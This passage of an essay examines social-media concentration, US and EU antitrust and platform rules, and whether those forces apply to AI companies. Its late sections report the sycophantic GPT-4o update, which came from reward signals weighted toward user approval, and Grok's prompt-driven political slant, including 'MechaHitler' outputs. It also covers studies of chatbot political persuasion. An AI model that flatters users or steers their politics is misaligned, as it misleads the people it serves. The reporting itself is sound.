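Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, avoided this problem by using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 American users whose ages, politics and interests came from an election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about the news, reposted each other's posts and chose whom to follow. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from accounts the user didn't follow.

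About 92% of the connections that formed were between users on the same political side. The most popular tenth of users had between 75% and 80% of all followers. Strongly partisan users also had slightly more followers than moderate ones, though the link was weak.

The software chose half of each feed by popularity, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right that these patterns appeared without any recommendation algorithm. A better test is their chronological version, in which the strangers' posts appeared newest first. The most popular user then had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But users still followed their own side just as much, and partisan users gained a larger advantage.

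In this simulation, ranking caused much of the inequality in attention, while the political division came from the users' own choices. Facebook's researchers found something similar in their 2015 study of the News Feed. Of the six changes that Larooij and Törnberg tried, only promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning clearly reduced the division, and only to about 87%. That change also made attention slightly more unequal.

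Simulated users can't get bored and leave, and nobody has a real network of this kind to compare the results with. The language model was also trained on text that people wrote on and about real platforms, so its simulated Democrats and Republicans may be caricatures. Two other models produced similar patterns, but they were probably trained on much the same text.

The more recent *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author from Meta, simulates 13,835 users. The researchers compared one result, the effect of adding news posts to a feed, with an experiment on people, and the effect was in the same direction in both. This is some evidence that such simulations can predict what people will click on next, but little evidence that they can predict how a whole network grows over several years.

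### Which harms need a single owner?

The table sorts the main harms by whether many small networks would prevent them. The assumption is that these networks can exchange messages, because small closed networks would still trap some of their users. The entries in the middle column are judgements rather than measurements.

| Harm | Would many connected networks prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
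| A company shuts a person out of public debate | Mostly | Another network can take them, though others may block it |
| A marketplace raises its fees because sellers can't leave | Mostly | Sellers could reach the same customers through a rival |
| A company secretly tries to swing an election | Mostly | No single company would reach enough voters |
| A company neglects a country's language, as in Myanmar | Partly | Some networks might hire reviewers, but small ones might not afford them |
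| People stay because they fear being left out | Partly | They could leave the company and keep their friends, but the social pressure would remain |
| False news and hostility spread | Very little | People choose whom to follow and what to share |
| Rumours lead to violence | Very little | They spread by text message too |
| Newspapers lose their classified advertising | No | A small website could offer it free |

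Apple and Google could still undermine what the first row describes by refusing to carry an app, as they did with Parler. A network with many servers therefore needs more than one way to get its apps onto people's phones.

Small networks also have no single owner who can remove a whole propaganda operation at once, the way Facebook eventually did in Myanmar. On a network like Mastodon, the people running each server would have had to decide separately whether to remove it, and the army could have set up its own server, as Gab did.

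## What have competition and platform laws changed?

American judges have twice ruled that Google held illegal monopolies, but no court has broken up any of the large platforms. The FTC lost its case against Meta, mainly because the market had changed by the time of the trial. Europe has written detailed rules for the biggest companies, which have changed the companies' behavior more than their market shares. Europe's earlier privacy law gave Google and Facebook a temporary advantage over smaller firms.

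### Harm when the price is zero

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged companies by the consumer-welfare standard. A company does not break the law just by being large. Its conduct is illegal if it weakens competition in a way that gives consumers higher prices, fewer goods or worse quality. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, made the best-known case for this approach in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Courts had been blocking some mergers to protect small firms, and Bork argued that this made shoppers pay higher prices.

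This standard is difficult to apply to free services, because higher prices are the easiest of these harms to measure. The loss to users when Facebook shows more advertisements or collects more data is hard to measure.

Khan's 2017 article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, took its title from Bork's book. One of its main targets was the rule on predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals. Since 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court has required proof that the company is likely to recover its losses later. Khan argued that Amazon could escape this test because its investors rewarded growth and tolerated losses for years. After the owner of Diapers.com rejected an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30% and was reportedly on course to lose $100 million in three months. The owner sold to Amazon in 2010, and Amazon later reduced its discounts. Khan proposed that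 courts presume predation when a dominant platform sells below cost, or that lawmakers regulate platforms like utilities, which must serve everyone on equal terms.

Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, and his co-authors defended the consumer welfare standard in *Requiem for a Paradox* (2019). They argued that it already covers quality and innovation, and that judges with several competing aims could justify almost any ruling. Cheap nappies also benefit parents. Amazon closed Diapers.com in 2017, saying it could not make the business profitable, so it doesn't seem to have recovered its losses there. Khan's theory is that Amazon also gained by frightening other start-ups, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

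The cases against Google and Meta suggest that defenders of the old standard were partly right. Judges found ways to apply it to free services, and the government won two of the three cases on liability. It had more trouble getting a judge to order a breakup afterwards.

### The payments that survived

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search and the text advertisements that appear with the results. In 2021, Google paid phone makers, phone companies and browser developers more than $26 billion, most of it to Apple, to make it their default search engine. Mehta found that these contracts shut rivals out of much of the market and denied them the users whose clicks help a search engine improve. People searched for free, but Google had adjusted its auctions to charge advertisers more without their noticing, according to the Congressional Research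 Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

Mehta announced the remedy in September 2025. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or two of its AI products. It must give qualified competitors some of its index of web pages and some of its data on what people click. It must also supply them with search results for five years while they build their own, although in the first year a competitor may use these results for no more than 40% of its queries. A committee of technical experts will help supervise the remedy for six years.

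The government had also asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, through which Americans make about 20% of their searches. He wrote that the government had "overreached", Fortune (2025) reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, he found that the government hadn't shown that milder remedies would fail, and that there was ample evidence Google had kept its monopoly partly by lawful means, such as having the best search engine. His other reasons were that the illegal contracts had not closed off Chrome, which Google already owned, that most of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

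His most disputed decision was to let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts aren't exclusive and last no more than a year. Google gave Apple 36% of its revenue from searches in Apple's browser, according to evidence at the trial. Suppose Google earns $50 a year from one iPhone owner's searches and passes $18 to Apple. A new search engine that earns only $15 from the same person can't match that even if it hands over all of it, so Google would remain the default without an exclusive contract.

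Mehta worried that a ban on payments would hurt phone makers and small browser companies that rely on the money. He said he was prepared to reconsider if competition did not recover (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). State governments want the appeals court to impose the ban now, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

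Google is appealing the whole ruling. It mainly argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as reported in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. Google and the government are still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out the remedies he ordered.

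### The exchange Google kept

A news site that sells advertising usually depends on several Google products. Google's ad server, traditionally called DFP, selects the advertisement for each space. An exchange called AdX auctions the space, and Google Ads places bids for advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges on the open web. PPC Land reported that Google held 91% of the ad-server market.

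Google keeps about $200 of every $1,000 that advertisers spend through AdX. A rival exchange might charge only $100, but it would not bring the same bids from Google Ads customers. AdX also sent its live bids only to sites that used DFP, so a site that left DFP to save money could lose many of its best bidders. Brinkema found that tying AdX and DFP together in this way was illegal.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that makes DFP's final choice between bids. If that didn't restore competition, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP. Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies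 that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that she thought separating the products would be too complex, noted that the government had no committed buyer, and accepted Google's argument that courts don't order sales in cases about tying.

Google must instead open the products to rivals. AdX will have to send live bids to competing ad servers and to Prebid, a free program that many publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. Google must also share more data and stop Google Ads from favouring its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". But it had told the judge that anything less than a breakup would lead to "competition-by-decree", with its lawyers and the court acting as permanent "ad tech bureaucrats". Google replied that the government's only real reason for wanting a sale was distrust, which the law doesn't accept as grounds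 for a breakup.

The government had grounds to distrust Google. According to Montoya, the government's evidence was that Google had repeatedly found new ways to favour itself after giving up old ones, and had broken orders from regulators abroad. If AdX sent its bids to a rival ad server a fraction of a second late, the rival would lose auctions and few outsiders would notice. A company that didn't own both an exchange and an ad server would have no reason to cause the delay, so a sale would remove Google's incentive to cheat. Conduct rules leave that incentive in place and rely on a monitor to catch cheating.

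Publishers will have to wait for any benefit. The two sides filed a draft judgment on 2 October that left many points in dispute, including whether Google should have six months or twelve to open its ad exchange. Brinkema had not signed it by 6 October, according to Rijo's *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (2026). The rules will last six years, not the fifteen the government requested. The newspaper companies Gannett and Daily Mail and a large group of website publishers are also suing Google in New York. Google wants to delay the trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

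### Too late for Instagram

In the FTC's case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg never decided whether the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competition. The law the FTC relied on lets it stop only violations that are happening or about to happen. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary of the ruling, the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, whether or not it had been one when it bought the companies in 2012 and 2014.

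The FTC argued that Meta had a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube were close substitutes. When TikTok arrived in the United States, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. When TikTok went offline for half a day in January 2025, people turned mostly to Facebook and Instagram, then to YouTube. With both rivals included, Meta's market share appears to be less than a third. Boasberg thought including YouTube was more debatable, but held that Meta would not have a monopoly even without it, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*.

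An outage is imperfect evidence of competition. It shows where people go when an app disappears, but a company's power depends on whether they would leave if the app became slightly worse. People may eat crisps when their only local restaurant is closed, but the restaurant could still raise its prices without losing them. TikTok's arrival is stronger evidence, because Meta lost users' time while its apps were working normally and then rebuilt both to resemble TikTok.

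The FTC also said Meta had raised its "quality-adjusted price", meaning the product had become worse while remaining free. Boasberg seemed to accept that this could be evidence of a monopoly, which supports defenders of the consumer-welfare standard. But he didn't believe people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier. This comparison favors Meta, because most software improves over a decade. A fairer test would compare today's apps with what they would have become if Instagram had stayed independent, but nobody can observe that.

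The FTC has appealed. If Boasberg's reading of the law stands, a company that buys a promising rival will be safe from this kind of case if the market changes before trial. The agency could have tried to stop both purchases at the time, but Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue in 2012, so it would have been hard to prove that it was a future threat to Facebook.

### Why breakups have failed

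American competition agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

| Case | Government sued | Ruling on monopoly | Ruling on remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024: illegal monopoly | September 2025: Google keeps Chrome |
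| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: illegal monopoly | September 2026: Google keeps AdX |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: no current monopoly | None |

These cases took so long that each judge had to rule on a market that had changed since the case began. ChatGPT came out after the government had sued Google over search. Mehta mentioned it twice in his 2024 ruling on the monopoly and 28 times in his ruling on the remedy a year later. He complained that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball". Brinkema also gave weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt advertising on websites.

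Both judges therefore treated a future threat to Google as a reason for caution. Yet Mehta had found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. His caution is defensible, since a sale is hard to reverse and chatbots may weaken Google more than any court could. But a fast-moving industry will nearly always have some new technology that might solve the problem, and if courts wait for it, the company benefits from every year of delay.

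Judges have also long been wary of breaking up companies, especially ones that grew mainly by building their own business instead of buying others, a former Justice Department lawyer told the ABA Journal. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. AT&T broke up in 1984, ten years after the government sued, but under a settlement. Meta and Google's advertising business both grew partly through acquisitions, which should have helped the government. But the FTC couldn't prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, and Brinkema ruled that the government hadn't shown that Google's purchases of two advertising firms, DoubleClick and Admeld, were anticompetitive.

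Two bills in Congress would have restricted large platforms, but neither became law. One would have banned them from favouring their own products. The other, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, was more drastic and would have barred them from owning certain businesses that compete with their users. A ban on ownership is simpler to enforce because courts don't have to judge each practice separately, but it can also forbid arrangements that benefit consumers.

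Investors seem untroubled by Mehta's ruling. In the year after it, the share price of Google's parent company rose by 45%, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Much of that rise reflects hopes for Google's AI, so it doesn't measure only investors' reaction to the remedy.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

Competition cases were also slow in Europe. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google a total of €8.25 billion in three cases between 2017 and 2019, though a court later annulled one of the fines. The first case, about Google favouring its own shopping service, took seven years. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 to avoid such delays by setting out in advance what the largest platforms must and must not do.

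The act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The first six were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and the Commission added Booking.com's owner in 2024. Most of the duties took effect for the first six in March 2024.

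A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. It must let people remove most of its preinstalled apps and choose a different browser or search engine. Apple has to allow other app stores on the iPhone. A marketplace may not punish sellers for charging less elsewhere. The FTC accuses Amazon of doing this in America. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales, or 20% for repeated offences, and can order the sale of a business if a company breaks the rules systematically.

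The first fines, in April 2025, were much smaller. Apple had to pay €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its store. Meta had to pay €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or let it combine their data for advertising. Each fine equalled roughly one or two days of the company's profit. But Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a free version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, so the threat of further penalties seems to have had some effect.

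Companies have also complied in ways that kept much of their control. Apple allowed rival app stores, but developers who chose its new terms had to pay €0.50 a year for each installation above a million. A free app with ten million European users would have owed €4.5 million a year, which gave its developer a strong reason to stay on the old terms. Apple also withheld some features from European customers, including one for using an iPhone from a Mac, and blamed the act's requirements.

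WhatsApp opened its service to other messaging apps in Europe in November 2025. The first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, were little known, and their users can write only to WhatsApp users who have opted in. Signal, a rival known for its privacy, had said it would not connect because it did not want to rely on another company to protect its users' messages. The duty to connect covers messaging but not social networks. A user like Ana, who wanted to leave her old network without losing her hundred friends, would still have to persuade them to move with her.

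### Risk reports and researchers

The Digital Services Act, also passed in 2022, covers what platforms show people rather than how they treat competitors. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess how their services contribute to risks such as illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their work. The companies must also offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user, and tell users why their posts were removed. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide sales.

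At least one company has withdrawn a feature because of the act. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and within four months TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the act. It fined X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers.

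Researcher access may prove the most useful part of the law, because it could let academics study feeds without the permission they needed from Meta in 2020. Since October 2025, European regulators have been able to approve a research project on these risks and order a platform to supply unpublished data. The platform can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but it no longer decides which questions researchers study.

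The act has weaknesses too. Companies assess their own risks and pay their own auditors. Its effect on harm is hard to measure because it applied to all the largest platforms throughout the EU at about the same time, leaving no similar European country for comparison. Enforcement has also caused a diplomatic dispute with the United States, whose government regards the act as censorship. In December 2025 that government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the act, from entering the country.

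### What a privacy law did to small companies

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that it brought Europeans annoying pop-ups but also more control over their data. GDPR also shows how applying the same rule to everyone can favour large companies.

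Most websites use software from outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or add share buttons. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it did, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. This helped privacy, since fewer firms received people's data. But websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, especially those owned by Google and Facebook.

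A company can lose business and still gain market share if its rivals lose proportionally more. Suppose Google's software is on 80 websites and two small rivals are on ten each. If Google loses two websites and each rival loses five, Google's share of the total rises from 80% to 89%. Websites could be liable for what their vendors did with data, so a vendor with a large legal department may have looked safer.

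The GDPR's overall effect on concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, as websites went back to using more vendors. The effect lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The GDPR therefore did its most lasting damage to competition in the market where Google was already strongest, but it did not permanently give Google control of the web, contrary to what some of its opponents suggest.

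Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger side effect among Android apps. They estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps had fallen by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but some of the apps that developers never made might have become popular.

### Have users moved?

Mozilla said that daily iPhone users of its Firefox browser roughly doubled in Germany and France after the Digital Markets Act made Apple show people a list of browsers. That is a large gain for Mozilla, but it changes the market little. For example, if a browser doubled its share from 1% to 2%, 98% of people would still be using other browsers.

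Choice screens for search engines have had similarly modest results. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues studied the screens that Google had to introduce on Android phones after earlier competition cases, and found that they reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point in Europe. The effect was much larger in Russia because many people there already knew and liked a local search engine, Yandex.

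In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested several remedies on Americans who used Google on their computers. Making people choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them kept it afterwards. Many had underestimated it. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back, which suggests they gave little thought to which search engine they used.

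These results count against part of Mehta's remedy. He declined to require choice screens or ban payments for defaults, and relied heavily on making Google share data. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Google's click data to Microsoft would have little effect on market shares. The data might help a new search engine more, since Microsoft already has plenty of its own. But a new search engine also needs people to try it, and under Mehta's ruling Google can still outbid it for the default.

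Conduct rules have done more to change what companies do. Europeans can install a rival app store, use Instagram with less tracking and message people on a few other services from WhatsApp. Most haven't used these options to leave the dominant companies' services, and Google still handled about nine in ten European searches in 2025. In the United States, the largest change the law has forced on Meta's apps came from the lawsuits over teenagers' health rather than competition law.

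## Do the forces that concentrated the platforms also act on AI companies?

The judges in both Google cases gave weight to the chance that AI would bring the company new competition. That competition would do less to reduce concentration if a few companies also came to dominate AI. The strongest force behind Facebook's growth, people's need to be where their friends are, hardly affects chatbots. But high computing costs and default placement on phones do favour large AI companies, and Google benefits from both. Training a chatbot to please its users has also caused problems similar to those of ranked feeds. A chatbot's owner can change its political answers overnight, though the best experiment so far suggests that hidden persuasion has little effect.

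### A chatbot needs no friends

Ana had 100 friends on an old social network, so she gained nothing from a better one until most of them moved. A chatbot answers her questions just as well if none of her friends use it. She can also use two assistants and ask both the same question.

In 2011 Google opened a social network, Google+, and promoted it through its other products, but few people used it and Google closed it in 2019. But its chatbot, Gemini, grew from about 7% of the consumer market in December 2024 to nearly 30% by August 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). In October Google's parent company said that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, PPC Land reported. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion *weekly* users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A monthly figure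 includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom a weekly figure usually leaves out, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

Some weaker network effects remain. A company with more users has more conversations to learn from, and software makers connect their products to the most popular assistants first. Neither effect stopped Gemini from catching up.

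Switching assistants may become harder as they remember more, because an assistant that knows a user's job, family and unfinished projects is more useful than one that doesn't. But an assistant can also write down what it knows for the user to take elsewhere. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and asked participants who already used another assistant to bring a "handoff document" it had written about their preferences. Facebook users can't move their friends to another network this way. After four weeks, participants' average rating of the new chatbot had risen from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5. The researchers paid participants to use it, so the experiment shows that switching is practical but not that people would switch without being paid.

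Connected accounts are harder to move. An assistant needs separate permissions to read a person's email and manage her calendar, and she has to grant them again if she switches to another assistant. Google has an advantage because it already runs many people's email and calendars.

### The cost of computing

Economies of scale are stronger in AI than they were for the platforms. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and computing power than Mark Zuckerberg needed to start Facebook in a student dormitory.

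The suppliers are concentrated too. Nvidia makes at least 80% of AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about two-thirds of the world's spending on cloud computing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of the money that businesses paid in 2025 for direct access to AI models, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. PPC Land reports these figures from a brief by two technology policy specialists, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, supporting the government in the Google search appeal.

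Falling prices work against concentration. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best private ones. Once a free model can do a job well, no company can charge much more for that job than the computing costs.

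Social networks had no equivalent of an open-weight model. A rival that copied all of Facebook's software would still have had none of its users, whereas a copied AI model works as well as the original. Older AI abilities therefore spread quickly, and scale keeps only the newest ones with a few companies. A lead of a few months may matter a great deal to a company doing research, though it means little to someone drafting a letter.

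### Stakes instead of takeovers

Google bought AI firms at about the time Facebook was buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2013 it paid $44 million for DNNresearch, which brought it Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and in 2014 it paid $650 million for DeepMind. The leading start-ups have since become too expensive for most companies to buy, so the big technology companies invest in them and sell them computing power instead.

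Google is one of the largest investors in Anthropic, which has promised to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips. If Google owned a tenth of a rival, it would lose only 90 cents for every dollar of profit that moved from Gemini to the rival, and it would earn some of that back by selling the rival computing power. Thayer and Ramzanali argue that Google therefore gains whichever company wins.

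This is still milder than Facebook's takeover of Instagram in 2012, because Anthropic makes its own products and competes with Gemini. Most new platforms ran out of money before they had enough users, but a company that can promise $200 billion is unlikely to fail that way. Anthropic's dependence on a competitor for chips and computing is a more realistic worry.

### Google's defaults

Default placement has changed the least of these mechanisms. Judge Mehta saw the danger and extended his search remedies to AI. Badini (2025) explains in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* that Google accepted some rules for its AI products but wanted them narrower than those for search, because the ruling that it held an illegal monopoly had not covered AI. Mehta mostly sided with the government.

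His judgment covers Gemini and any successor. Google may not require a company to use one of its products in order to receive payments for, or access to, another. A phone maker can choose Google for search and a rival for the voice assistant, or make different choices for each phone model. AI companies can also qualify to receive the search data and results that Google must share, but they may not train language models on the results.

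Google can still pay to be the default. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, asked the appeals court in August 2026 to ban such payments for both search and AI. It argues that Google is using the same tactic to take over AI that it used to build its search monopoly. Google has been paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. In January 2026 Apple also chose Gemini to power its assistant, Siri.

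The Samsung deal fits the argument better than the Apple deal. Apple is paying Google for Gemini, reportedly $1 billion, so Google did not simply buy the position. The group answers that Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for the search default, and so in effect subsidises Apple's use of Gemini. That is possible, but Apple might have chosen Gemini anyway. Gemini also improved greatly while its market share was rising, and the group's figures can't separate the effects of better answers and defaults. Some of Gemini's growth probably came at the expense of ChatGPT, the market leader, which would have made the market less concentrated.

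On the other hand, people tend to keep the default. When Allcott and colleagues changed some Americans' search engine to Bing, many never changed it back. If assistants become equally good for everyday questions, defaults will matter more, because users will have less reason to look for another.

Google argues on appeal that it won its search customers by competing fairly, and that any remedy should only ban certain terms in its contracts. It has also pointed to AI companies as new competitors. The American Economic Liberties Project replies that such bans took effect in February 2026 and that Google's share of American searches shows no sign of shrinking. But six months is a short time for people to change their habits, and the group would want stronger remedies in any case.

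Europe has gone further on phones, where the European Commission told Google in July 2026 to open Android to rival assistants. This could eventually let a user summon ChatGPT by voice. Google is challenging the order in court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). It is also fighting a separate order to share search data, saying that sharing it could expose people's private searches.

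### Subscriptions and advertisements

A social network that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. An AI company that sells subscriptions has a weaker reason to encourage long use, because every answer uses computing power. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent. If she asks 500 questions, the company keeps $15, and if she asks 1,500, it keeps $5. The company wants her to value the service enough to keep subscribing, but it earns nothing extra when she spends more time on it.

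Advertising can make extra questions profitable. If an answer costs one cent to produce and brings in two cents from advertisers, 1,000 extra questions add $10 of profit instead of costing $10. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers, but a user can't easily tell whether an answer favours the company whose advertisement appears next to it.

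### The update that flattered everyone

A chatbot can learn to please people too much even without advertising. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a question, and the company scores them using several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

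Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for half, the flattering one wins 0.75 to 0.65, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. By Sunday the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term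 feedback".

Training a chatbot on users' approval closely resembles engagement ranking. In both cases, a company treats people's quick reactions as a measure of what is good for them, and gets more of whatever produces those reactions. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking selected political posts that readers didn't prefer. OpenAI's users approved of answers that served them badly. Competition may not help, since a company whose chatbot doesn't flatter users could lose them to one whose chatbot does.

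One difference is that people press a thumbs-up button deliberately, while a feed also counts how long they look at an argument. OpenAI also reversed its change within days and published an account of its mistake, whereas Facebook used engagement ranking for years. But this flattery was obvious, and a model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might have stayed in use much longer.

### Grok's instructions

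The clearest examples of an owner's power over a chatbot come from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. Much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt, written instructions the company gives it before each conversation. Three times in 2025, changes to Grok's prompt altered its political answers.

In February, Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that somebody had changed the prompt to protect the two men and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. Musk had often promoted the same claim. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's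 prompts.

In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new prompt instructing it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025), and xAI removed the instruction. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", but it was unclear whether he was driving the changes (Fortune, 2025).

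xAI could easily change Grok's politics but had trouble controlling the result. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData (2025) reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on the economy and government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

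Publishing the prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes a model's answers, either. The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder after xAI removed the February instruction. The company may also have changed the model's training, which outsiders can't inspect.

### How persuasive is a conversation?

Owners can change what a chatbot tells people about politics, and chatbots instructed to persuade people can change their opinions. In the largest test, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The most effective model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.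 A month later, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Training made a large difference to how persuasive the models were. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

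Two of the results are reassuring about concentrated power. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. This counts against Tufekci's fear that whoever knows most about each voter will be the most persuasive. The British researchers also trained a small open-weight model to choose persuasive replies, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore available beyond the leading companies, including to many more people who might misuse it.

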